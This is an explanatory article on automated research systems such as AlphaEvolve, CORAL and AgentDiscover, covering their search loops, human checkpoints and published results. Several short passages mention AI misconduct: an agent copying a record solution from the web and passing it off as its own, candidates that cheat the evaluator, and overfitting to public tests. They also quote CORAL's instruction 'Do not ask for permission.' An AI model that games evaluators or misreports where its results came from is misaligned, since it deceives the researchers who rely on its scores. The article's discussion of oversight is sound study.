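# When composed pipelines of narrow research tools become an autonomous research agent

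## What are the parts of an automated research system?

An automated research system is software that proposes solutions to a problem, tests them and uses the results to decide what to propose next. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to DENDRAL, a 1960s project that used hand-written rules of thumb to infer the structure of molecules. In recent systems, a language model writes the proposals. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text; it takes in text and produces more text, including computer code. Each call to the model produces one answer. The model does not run the code in that answer, and the next call has no record of the last one unless another program supplies it.

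Engineers surround the model with parts that run the code, score it, store past attempts and choose among them. Each part does a narrow job, but when joined in a loop they can work on a problem for days unattended. It is then no longer obvious whether the whole is a set of tools or an autonomous researcher.

### The parts, on one problem

Place 26 circles, of any sizes, inside a square with sides of length 1. No two may overlap and none may stick out. Make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Research groups use this problem so often that it has become a standard test. If circle $i$ has its centre at $(x_i, y_i)$ and radius $r_i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of circles $i$ and $j$, the rules are

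$$r_i \le \min(x_i,\; 1-x_i,\; y_i,\; 1-y_i) \ \text{ for every circle}, \qquad d_{ij} \ge r_i + r_j \ \text{ for every pair},$$

and the aim is to maximise $\sum r_i$. The first condition keeps every circle inside the square, and the second keeps the centres of any two circles at least as far apart as their radii added together. A plain five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1 gives a sum of 2.5, and squeezing a 26th circle into one of the gaps brings it to about 2.54. The best results are not far above that. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists 2.634 as the record before language models, 2.63586 from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, and 2.63598 from a later system called ShinkaEvolve.

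A candidate is one proposed solution that the system submits for scoring, usually a program rather than a list of coordinates. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reprints a typical first candidate for this problem. The program puts one circle in the centre, eight in a ring around it and sixteen in an outer ring. That makes 25, and the comments in the code include no separate position for the last circle. The program then expands each circle until it touches the edge of the square, and wherever two circles overlap, it shrinks both by the same factor. For example, two circles with radii 0.3 and 0.2 whose centres are 0.4 apart would shrink to radii of 0.24 and 0.16.

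A candidate program can search for an arrangement of circles instead of placing them directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) mostly used programs that search within a time limit, say 100 seconds, and scored each program by the best arrangement it found. Calling a language model is slow and expensive, but the program it writes can then try millions of arrangements cheaply. The task text in *SeaEvo* (2026) instead specifies a program that puts each circle in a specific position, with no search. It also gives the model geometric hints, such as that dense packings often follow hexagonal patterns, so part of what a system "discovers" depends on what people put in the prompt.

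The evaluator is the program that runs a candidate and returns its score. For circles, it checks the rules above and adds up the radii. The experiment runner starts a program, stops it when the time is up and collects the output. In a small system, the evaluator and runner may be a few lines of the same script. They are separate when a system can try out an idea without submitting it for a score.

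The search rule decides which earlier candidates the next one builds on. Georgiev and colleagues explain it using hill-climbing, which makes a small change, keeps it if the score goes up, and repeats until no small change helps. Hill-climbing can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so larger systems keep many candidates at once. The harness is all the code around the language model. It feeds the model context, runs its output and stores the results. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) count the prompts, the evaluation and the management of parallel runs as parts of the harness.

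A harness can be small. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes one written in about 400 lines of Python. In each round it sends the model the best program so far, a scoreboard and the last twelve ideas with their outcomes. The model returns one new idea and a complete replacement program. A separate checker, which shares no code with that program, verifies the packings, and the new program replaces the old one only if the total score improves. Fifteen rounds cost $27.72 in model use, and Packomania, a website that has kept packing records since 1998, accepted ten new records for sizes between 101 and 114 circles. The starting program already beat all ten previous records before the first call to the model, so the result is less impressive than the title suggests. The loop raised the total score over twelve problem sizes from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1 percent.

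In Sander's system the model gets one call per round, so when it returned no usable code in the third round, the round was over. A coding agent, by contrast, is a language model that writes and runs code with tools over many steps and chooses its own next step. It can read an error message, repair the program and try again before it submits anything. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes a session on a smaller version of the problem, with 15 circles. The agent queries a database of earlier ideas and candidates, runs experiments with tools that it may first have to write, and submits a program. A server scores the program and replies with a message on how the search is going, and the agent then decides what to do next.

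### Four steps in a loop

Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, a paper about a system of that name, give a description general enough to cover both designs. A task consists of a description $x$ and an evaluator $E$. After $t$ steps the system has a memory $\mathcal{M}_t$, which holds earlier candidates and their scores. Each round then has four steps:

1. Retrieve: select from $\mathcal{M}_t$ a working context $\hat{\mathcal{M}}_t$, the part of the record that the next proposal will draw on.
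2. Propose: write a new candidate $y_{t+1}$ from the task description and that context.
3. Evaluate: compute $E(x, y_{t+1}) = (s_{t+1}, f_{t+1})$, where $s$ is the score and $f$ is any further feedback, such as a note that two circles overlap.
4. Update: add what the round produced to the memory, which becomes $\mathcal{M}_{t+1}$.

Nothing in this scheme settles who does the work. A person, fixed code or a model could carry out any of the steps.

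| Step | A person | Fixed code | A model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | A mathematician picks an old packing to improve | A script puts the best program and twelve past ideas into the prompt, as in Sander | A coding agent looks through past attempts and opens the ones it wants, as in Qu and colleagues |
| Propose | A programmer writes the starting program | A classical search nudges one circle at random | A language model writes a new program |
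| Evaluate | A referee checks the result | A checker tests for overlaps and adds up the radii | A second agent reads the program and rejects it if it cheats, as in Ishibashi and colleagues |
| Update | A researcher keeps a notebook | A script saves the program and its score | An agent writes notes for later rounds |

The loop is closed when each result feeds the next proposal without a person in between. Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that this is possible because both the candidate and the evaluator are programs, so a machine can repeat the loop as often as the budget allows. Circle packing suits this unusually well. Qu and colleagues concede that their method assumes a reasonably well-specified evaluator, and that for many important problems such an evaluator is hard to obtain or the right measure is ambiguous.

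Closed loops come in two designs. In a fixed pipeline, people write the search rule before the run and the model only proposes candidates. AlphaEvolve and Sander's script both work this way. In agent-run search, a coding agent decides what to look up, what to test, when to submit and what to abandon. Both designs can use the same evaluator program.

### The decisions around the loop

An automated research system depends on six decisions made outside the search itself. Before the system runs, someone has to choose the question, define how results are scored, set a budget, and decide which tools and networks the system may use. Afterwards, someone has to decide whether to accept a result and whether to use it.

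An AlphaEvolve user, as Bäuerle and colleagues describe it, supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. The evaluation function takes the most care. One mathematician in their study wanted to slice edges with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in a higher-dimensional space) as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions didn't show whether the search was getting closer, so the mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit, with a high penalty for every edge missed.

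Even for circle packing, whoever writes the evaluator must decide how much overlap to allow, because computers round numbers. According to *ThetaEvolve*, AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows none, ShinkaEvolve's allows one ten-millionth, and OpenEvolve, an open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, allows one millionth. On 26 and 32 circles, Sander's system matched the record or came within a millionth of it, a gap no larger than OpenEvolve's tolerance.

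The budget determines when the system stops. Sander set a cap of $30. The first $4.96 spent produced almost all of the improvement, 0.57, and the remaining $22.76 added about 0.02. He also tested an automatic stopping rule on the run's log and found that it would have ended the run after round nine at half the cost. With such a rule, fixed code stops the run within limits that a person has set.

Access to tools and networks determines what a system can read, change or contact outside its own workspace. In CORAL, a line in the task file turns web search on or off. Farahbakhsh and colleagues remove the agent's web tools by default and instruct it not to look up results online, but the agent's container keeps the network connection it needs to contact its model. On a packing problem, an agent with a browser could copy a good solution from a site that lists records and submit it as its own.

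Accepting a result can take more expertise than producing it. On one problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve found constructions whose proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs a computer can check, so the mathematicians had to go through them by hand. Using a result is a further step. A record packing can be listed in a table and never used. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also ran their system on code for graphics processors, where a faster version has no effect until an engineer or a script installs it.

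A human checkpoint is a point where the system cannot continue until a person makes or approves a decision. It can be at any of the six decisions or inside the loop, for instance if a person had to approve every candidate before the evaluator ran it. The ability to intervene is not a checkpoint, because the system does not wait for the person to act. CORAL gives its operator a live dashboard and a command to stop the run, but the run continues without the operator's input, and the instructions to its agents read "You are fully autonomous. Do not ask for permission."

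People can take no part in a system's search and still do a lot of work around it. Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish an inner loop, in which AlphaEvolve searches alone, from an outer loop, in which people frame the problem and interpret the results. The eleven mathematicians in their study usually checked a long run once a day or less. But in three months they set up more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each on average, and they often launched a short run, saw what was wrong with the set-up and started again with a revised one.

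### Tools, agents and two kinds of change

In everyday speech, a tool, such as a pocket calculator, answers or computes when someone asks it to. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, as a travel agent does when a client asks to get to Lisbon by Friday without specifying the route.

Researchers use both "agent" and "tool" for the same system. Georgiev and colleagues introduce AlphaEvolve as an "evolutionary coding agent" and in the next sentence call it a "tool for autonomously discovering" mathematical constructions. Like a tool, it takes a problem from the user and returns an answer, but it also goes through thousands of steps that the user never ordered. The language model inside AlphaEvolve does not choose these steps, however, because a fixed search rule selects its input each time. AlphaEvolve is therefore not a coding agent in the narrower sense used above. Philosophers and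 computer scientists have proposed sharper definitions of agency, but these conflict.

"More autonomous" can mean that a model has taken over the search from fixed code, or that people have given up some of the decisions around the search. Either can happen without the other. In CORAL, the agents control retrieval and much of the memory, but people still write the task description and the evaluator, set the time limits and decide on web access. Sander's script uses a simple search rule, and a person chose the problem and the budget. The script already fetches the current records from Packomania and formats results for submission. A few more lines of code could also choose the next target and submit the result, taking those two decisions away from people without changing the search rule.

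## How does a fixed discovery pipeline such as AlphaEvolve work?

AlphaEvolve's design comes from FunSearch (short for "searching in the function space"), an earlier Google DeepMind system. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch. Language models often produce statements that sound right but are wrong, so FunSearch tests each answer before using it. The model writes a short program, an evaluator runs it, and the search drops programs that do badly.

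*Materials science in the era of large language models*, a review article, describes how FunSearch applied this loop to two problems. The cap set problem is to find the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few containers as possible. FunSearch gave the model the best programs so far and asked it to combine parts of them into new ones. For cap sets, a small program checked whether the set was valid and counted its points.

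Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, presented the successor in May 2025 and compared the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Answers needed from the model | Millions | Thousands |
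| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |
| Material in the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores and background material |
| Scores it can optimise | One | Several |

### What the user supplies

A run starts from a working program, called the seed. The user puts the comments EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END around each part that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. For circle packing, the marked block might hold the function that places the circles, while the code that checks for overlaps and adds up the radii stays outside it. The seed can be as crude as a function that returns a constant, but it has to run. Google Cloud's product documentation, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, warns that the system does not turn a plain-language description or broken code into a working program.

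The user also writes the evaluator, which can return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that adding scores often improves the one the user cares about. They suspect that programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied examples to work from.

Instructions are the third input. They can include equations, code snippets or whole research papers. The user can also write several versions of a phrase, and the system picks one at random for each prompt.

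### The program database

AlphaEvolve keeps scored candidates in a program database, and its search rule selects from them. The rule borrows from two older methods that keep the candidates varied.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015, sorts candidates by features other than their score and keeps the best one of each sort. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, give program length and code complexity as examples of such features. Picture a table with one cell for each combination of features. If candidate $y$ belongs in cell $c(y)$, and $A[c]$ is the program that cell $c$ currently holds, then $y$ enters the table when

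$$A[c(y)] \text{ is empty} \quad \text{or} \quad s(y) > s(A[c(y)]),$$

where $s$ is the score. A short program competes only with other short programs. A long program with a higher score cannot push it out, so the short one remains available as a starting point.

The system splits the candidate programs into groups called islands. New programs on an island descend from older programs on the same island, though the system sometimes copies a good program from one island to another. If one island gets stuck on a mediocre idea, the others can still find a better one.

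Novikov and colleagues describe the database in one paragraph, where they write that its algorithm is "inspired by a combination of" these two methods. They do not list the features, the number of islands or how often programs move between them, so outsiders cannot reproduce the search rule exactly. The missing details may not matter much, because *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system with islands that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published scores on five of nine benchmarks.

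### From prompt to score

The central loop of AlphaEvolve fits into six lines of code in Novikov and colleagues' paper. In words, they are:

1. The database supplies a parent program and some other programs as inspiration.
2. The prompt sampler builds a prompt from them.
3. A language model writes an edit.
4. The controller applies the edit to the parent, which gives a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
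6. The database stores the child with its results.

The model runs in the third line. Optionally, it can also suggest wording for future prompts, which the system stores and improves in a separate database, and grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as how simple a program is. In both cases, fixed code decides when to call the model and what to do with the answer.

The prompt contains the parent program, the other programs from the database, their scores, and the user's instructions. AlphaEvolve sends it to one of two language models, which in the 2025 version were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash produces more candidates because it is faster, and the stronger Pro model occasionally supplies a better idea.

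The model usually outputs edit blocks. Each block gives the exact lines to remove from the parent, followed by the lines that replace them. For very short programs, the user can have the model write out the whole program instead.

Testing a candidate can take far more computing than writing it. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. To save computing time, the user can set up tests of increasing difficulty, and a candidate goes on to the next test only if it did well in all the earlier ones. AlphaEvolve also runs many candidates in parallel, so one slow test does not hold up the rest.

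### One generation on circle packing

Suppose that a run on 26 circles has two islands and sorts programs by length. After a few hours the database might look like this, with invented scores:

| | Under 50 lines | 50 to 150 lines | Over 150 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island A | 2.541: a grid with one extra circle | 2.598: staggered rows | Empty |
| Island B | 2.512: two rings | 2.571: rings with adjusted radii | 2.619: repeated search from random starts |

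The search rule picks island A. It takes the staggered rows (2.598) as the parent and the grid (2.541) as inspiration. The prompt contains the task description, these two programs and their scores.

The last step of the parent program enlarges the circles one at a time. The model writes an edit that replaces this step with a routine that adjusts all the centres and radii together, and the controller applies the edit. The evaluator first runs the child program for five seconds to catch crashes and overlapping circles, then runs it for the full 100 seconds. The child program scores 2.611.

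The child is 170 lines long, so it goes into the empty cell on island A. Hill-climbing from the best program would have discarded it because its score is below the best in the run, but here it becomes a possible parent. If it had been 120 lines long, it would have replaced its parent. If it had also scored 2.590, the pipeline would have discarded it.

The prompt never included the best program in the run, which was on island B. The model could not look that program up, ask for a different parent or test its idea before submitting it, all of which a coding agent could do. The search rule draws the starting program for the next call, perhaps the two rings on island B.

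### What happens when parts are missing

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see which matter. They did this on two problems, the search for faster ways to multiply matrices and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size.

In the version without evolution, the model received the seed program every time and never saw an earlier candidate. In the version without context, the prompt lacked the background material on the problem. Each version did worse than the full system on both problems. On matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve also did worse when it used only a small model, when it could change only one function, and when the model could not suggest wording for prompts. The paper shows these results as curves averaged over three runs and gives no numbers for the size of each drop in performance.

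These tests show that building on earlier results helps, but not that MAP-Elites and islands work better than a simple rule, because the version without evolution ignored earlier results altogether. A fairer comparison would be a script like Sander's, which always builds on the best program so far. The elaborate rule may not be necessary. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, cite work by Gideoni and others in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary pipelines.

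### Results in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, starting each search from a simple or random construction. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of the problems, improved on it in about 20 percent, and fell short on the rest. Many of the matched constructions are probably already the best possible.

Most of the improvements are small. AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, up from the previous record of 592. It lowered a bound in Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets from 0.380927 to 0.380924. It made a larger gain in packing 12 hexagons of side 1 into a bigger hexagon, reducing the bigger hexagon's side from 4 to 3.942. Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, mathematicians from outside Google DeepMind, suggested most of the problems on which it set records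 and advised on how to state them for the system.

The best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. (For arithmetic with only 0 and 1, an earlier AI system had already reached 47.) The saving grows with size, because a program can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 grid of smaller matrices and apply the method again to each. For an $n \times n$ matrix, the number of multiplications then grows as

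$$n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.792} \quad \text{instead of} \quad n^{\log_4 49} \approx n^{2.807}.$$

Across 54 sizes of matrix, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method on 38, beat it on 14 and did worse on two.

### Results inside Google

Google's data centres run a scheduler, Borg, that assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have room, and that spare capacity then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

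$$\text{priority} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ is the same share for memory. The sum of the two fractions is smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal. The formula therefore favours machines that have plenty of room and on which the job would use equal shares of the free processor capacity and memory.

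Engineers tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it across Google's data centres. It recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity on average. The risk was limited because Borg uses the formula only to rank machines it has already found able to run the job.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. Training relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one heavily used calculation on a chip. One kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the tile size. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than with the rule experts had designed, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent. These figures would be consistent with the kernel taking up about a twentieth of the training time. Optimizing the kernel took days, whereas engineers had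 needed months. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say they take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

### From research system to product

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a post from May 2026, listed uses well beyond the original ones:

- AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which led to 30 percent fewer errors in detecting genetic variants.
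- A model for planning the flow of power through electricity grids had found workable solutions in 14 percent of cases, and after AlphaEvolve's changes it found them in over 88 percent.
- In Spanner, a Google database, AlphaEvolve cut the amount of extra data written to storage by 20 percent.
- It proposed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, which allowed Google to simulate molecules on its quantum processor.

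The post also says Google built a circuit design from AlphaEvolve into its next generation of TPUs, the company's own AI chips. This seems to be a bigger contribution than the one in the 2025 paper, where AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit and other design software independently found the same improvement.

On 9 July 2026 Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that the customer's own computers fetch candidates from Google's service, run the evaluator and send back the scores. Klarna, a payments company, tested nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its largest models.

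These figures come from promotional posts by Google and its customers, which do not list failures. Some of the claims are questionable. For example, a laboratory at Old Dominion University reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s model of how death rates change with age "with no prior knowledge of that literature", but the language model's training data probably included it.

Google DeepMind has since reported results from agents as well. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) used teams of agents. An idea entered the teams' shared notebook only after it had passed a computer-checked proof, according to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026).

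### What these systems evolve

A system's score can rise because it has found a new method, or only because it has found better settings for an old one. Pelleriti and colleagues studied 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run had 100 rounds. The study did not include AlphaEvolve, which typically uses thousands of model answers on a problem.

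To separate new methods from better settings, they describe a program as a structure $s$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, such as a step size or a number of repetitions. They then took a program from the middle of a run, with structure $s_0$, and measured

$$\Delta(s_0) = f^{\star}_{\text{evo}} - \max_{\theta} f(s_0(\theta)),$$

where $f^{\star}_{\text{evo}}$ is the best score in the whole run and the second term is the best score that tuning the numbers alone can reach. If $\Delta$ is zero or negative, the later rounds achieved nothing that tuning could not have done. For the tuning they used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for finding good settings in few trials, and allowed it 24 tests per program. On 13 of 15 such programs, all from mathematical problems, tuning matched or beat the final result of the run. In the most extreme case the run had reached 0.521 and tuning reached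 0.886.

The search was still needed, since an earlier part of the run had produced the structures that the tuning started from. But a method that uses less compute may be able to do much of the later work. The matrix program in Novikov and colleagues' paper shows both kinds of change. Over 15 successive edits, AlphaEvolve added random noise and a penalty that pulls values towards whole and half numbers. It also added eleven new settings and left a conventional tool to test values for them.

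Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model sort every edit into nine types. Adjusting numbers was the most common type. Edits that brought in an outside software library were rare, but their odds of raising the score were 3.6 times as high. That figure is shaky because it rests on 104 edits, and the model's labels agreed poorly with a human's only for this type. Changes to the program's structure raised the odds by a factor of 1.55.

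The searches also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier, usually about five rounds before. Some of this may be harmless, since an ordinary line of code can come back as part of a new idea, but the share of repeated lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Without the history of deletions in its prompt, a model has no record that a line it adds was abandoned earlier.

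On the programming problems, higher public scores did not always mean better programs. The systems tried to raise a public score, and Pelleriti and colleagues then ran the programs on hidden tests. On at least 30 percent of the problems they were checked on, two of the four systems had overfitted, producing programs that suited the public tests but did not improve on the hidden ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

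### What people do in a run

Gorantala and colleagues describe the human work around AlphaEvolve in unusual detail. They wanted to speed up fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. This kind of encryption protects privacy but is very slow, and a mistake in the code could make it insecure.

The team seeded AlphaEvolve with code that experts had already optimised for TPUs, and chose which functions it could change. They instructed the model to act as an expert in TPU performance and listed the chip's speed and memory limits. They also wrote four short suggestions, such as finding a new way to hide memory delays behind computation, and the system added one at random to each prompt.

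For one of the two encryption schemes, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate on them, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. It also checked that any change to the encryption settings kept a standard level of security. Candidates that passed these checks received a score based on their speed on a real TPU.

The team had to revise this set-up between runs. At first they scored individual operations, but faster operations did not make the whole computation faster, so they timed the whole computation instead. They also found that their tests for one function did not cover every value in a lookup table, and extended the tests so that a wrong program could not pass.

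A run used 100 TPUs, and within 24 hours AlphaEvolve had cut bootstrapping, a computationally intensive step in one of the schemes, from 10 to 4 milliseconds. It also made two operations in the other scheme 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest gain came from deleting an unnecessary conversion between number formats. A programmer then reviewed the best program and merged it into the original library.

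No person takes part in the loop, even in work as sensitive as encryption, but people review the resulting code afterwards. Gorantala and colleagues would like to reduce the work of reviewing with software that proves the new code equivalent to the old, but they call this an unsolved research problem.

The team chose to add the review, which is not part of AlphaEvolve. JetBrains, a software company that uses the cloud version, told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that its engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". Google's instructions for customers have four steps: define the problem, measure candidates, optimise, and apply the result. The instructions go straight from optimising to deployment, so a person checks the code only if the customer adds that step.

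## What changes when a coding agent runs the search?

In AlphaEvolve, fixed code picks the program to improve and decides whether the result stays in the database. In 2026, several research groups let the model make these choices, though some gave it only partial control.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues, who built AgentDiscover, find it ironic that the older systems are meant to surpass human design but still rely on humans to design the search. They cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computing power. They argue that under a fixed search rule, a stronger model can only write better candidates. If the model also runs the search, a stronger model should search better too.

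### Search rules that adapt

AdaEvolve and EvoX keep the search in code but let it change during a run. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe AdaEvolve as a three-level controller. It adjusts how widely each island explores, sets each island's share of the budget, and gives the model new guidance when progress stalls. For example, if the ring arrangements on one island stopped improving, the controller could shift model calls to an island with staggered rows.

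EvoX can replace the search rule. It evolves a policy for choosing the parent and the other programs in the prompt, and for varying the parent. A fixed progress monitor determines when a new policy takes over. Both systems can adjust to a problem their designers never saw, but only within the options the designers laid out.

Qu and colleagues group both systems with AlphaEvolve because the model still answers one prompt at a time and does not choose what to explore next. EvoX is a useful comparison for agent-run search because its search rule adapts even though no coding agent runs the search.

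### A coding agent under a fixed rule

Vesper, built by Ishibashi and colleagues, keeps the fixed rule and replaces the single model call with a coding agent. The rule picks a parent from the top fifth of programs by score with probability 0.7, and from the rest otherwise. After every 50 candidates, the system copies the best tenth of each of its five islands to the neighbouring islands.

The agent then has up to an hour in its own copy of the code to test and repair its program before the official scoring. It can also query a database of earlier attempts, but it can use even a good program from there only as reference, and the fixed rule still picks the parents.

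*Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (Yu and Yang, 2026) also lets coding agents rewrite their own instructions. In each round, its system, EvE, gives two agents the same earlier programs. Each agent submits a new program and may revise its own instructions. The agent with the better program gains rating points under the Elo system used in chess. Fixed code uses the agents' ratings and the programs' scores to draw the material for the next round.

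### CORAL: shared folders and prompts to reflect

In CORAL, an agent chooses which earlier program to build on, instead of code making that choice. The agent reads the task, looks at the leaderboard and opens the attempts that seem useful. It can return to any earlier program with one command, test a change in its own workspace and submit when it judges the program ready.

The memory consists of three ordinary folders that all agents in a run share:

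- *Attempts* holds every submitted program's record, with its score and a comment on what the agent changed.
- *Notes* holds what the agents have learned. In one note, an agent recorded that moving an operation to a less busy part of a processor had cut a program from 1,187 to 1,181 cycles. It explained why the same change failed elsewhere and listed what to try next.
- *Skills* holds reusable scripts with instructions.

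On a problem about packing irregular tiles, the agents kept a folder of approaches that had never worked. Agents write notes that other agents may read, rather than sending each other messages.

With no fixed rule to push them on, agents can get absorbed in tiny improvements or forget to use the memory. Qu and colleagues therefore added prompts that they call heartbeats. Despite the name, the default prompts depend on the number of evaluations and not on the clock:

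| When | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| After each evaluation | A note on what worked, what was surprising and what to try next |
| After every ten evaluations, counted across all agents | A summary of the shared notes, a list of open questions, and skills made from proven techniques |
| After five evaluations in a row without improvement | A fundamentally different approach, starting from the best attempt |

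A manager program interrupts the agent and restarts it with its latest score and the prompt. Agents can change this schedule or add their own prompts, but they can't delete the first two.

The third prompt, like AlphaEvolve's islands, is meant to stop the search from settling on one idea. But an agent can ignore the prompt, because it isn't enforced in code as the islands are.

### AgentDiscover: a database and fresh agents

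A long session becomes expensive because the model re-reads its whole context at every step. Suppose each step adds $a$ tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge for model use. Over $n$ steps the model reads about

$$a(1 + 2 + \dots + n) \approx \frac{an^2}{2}$$

tokens. Two sessions of half the length read half as many in total, before counting what the second agent reads to catch up. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but the cost still grows with the length of the session.

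AgentDiscover therefore ends a session when the agent has stalled or when a fresh start would be cheaper. The agent writes down what it learned, including from experiments that never became candidates, and a new agent takes over without the old one's reasoning. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also expect a fresh agent to find new ideas more easily, because it isn't anchored to its predecessor's thinking.

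The new agent catches up by querying a graph database that stores ideas, candidates, sessions and lessons, among other items. Links between the items show which idea a candidate uses and which program it came from. The agent can look up the best candidate for each idea, which amounts to MAP-Elites with ideas as the cells. It can also look up every idea tried no more than twice, or set such rules aside and use its own judgment. Agents can read the database freely but can write to it only through a few fixed commands.

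The agent has to predict the score before each submission. The server's reply contains the actual score, the prediction, the distance to the target and the number of candidates left in the session. It also includes an instruction to refine a promising idea, or to switch to another if the numbers show that the agent is stuck. From the fifth candidate on, the reply can include a note that a new session would probably cost less.

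Between sessions, an optional meta agent reads the search agents' reasoning alongside their scores, looks for habits that worked and writes guidance for later sessions. It can't see the evaluator or the candidate programs. Its instructions leave the choice of what to try next to the search agent but give the meta agent the job of "deciding how to think about the problem."

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a public code repository from March 2026, applies coding agents to training nanochat, a small language model, on a single graphics processor. Farahbakhsh and colleagues group it with projects that run coding agents autonomously on an optimisation target, and Qu and colleagues cite it as work in a similar direction to CORAL. Neither paper compares its own system with autoresearch.

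### Who controls each step

AdaEvolve, EvoX, Vesper, CORAL and AgentDiscover divide the four steps as follows:

| System | Retrieve | Propose | Evaluate | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | Code whose settings adapt | One model answer | Evaluator program | Code |
| EvoX | A policy that the system evolves | One model answer | Evaluator program | Code |
| Vesper | A fixed rule picks the parent; the agent may look up other attempts | A coding agent, after its own tests | Evaluator program, then optionally a second agent that checks for cheating | Code stores the program and the agent's summary |
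| CORAL | The agent | The agent, after its own tests | Evaluator program, when the agent submits | Code records scores; agents write notes and skills |
| AgentDiscover | The agent, by query | The agent, after its own tests | Evaluator program, when the agent submits | Code records scores and what the agent read; agents write ideas, lessons and tools |

In CORAL and AgentDiscover, people still supply the evaluator. The agents can submit to it but aren't supposed to see its code. People also set the target. Each AgentDiscover session starts with a score to beat, and CORAL's task file for one problem gave the best known result. The agent can learn from the target how much improvement is possible, which it might not find out alone.

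Agents in AgentDiscover and CORAL can abandon an idea, but they can't decide to stop spending money on the problem. If a search agent in AgentDiscover closes its session, the system opens another, and this continues until the budget runs out. CORAL restarts an agent within seconds if its process stops. People also control access to the network. Farahbakhsh and colleagues allowed web search on only two of their 24 problems.

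### Results on Anthropic's kernel task

The most informative comparison uses a programming test that Anthropic once gave to job applicants. The task is to speed up a kernel that walks through a tree of numbers on a simulated processor, combining an input with the number at each position to choose the next branch. The score is the number of processor cycles the kernel takes, so lower is better. The starting program takes 147,734 cycles, and the best known result was 1,363.

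Qu and colleagues ran the task with Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic:

| System | Best cycles | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2,740 | 363 |
| CORAL, one agent | 1,350 | 56 |
| CORAL, four agents | 1,103 | 596 |

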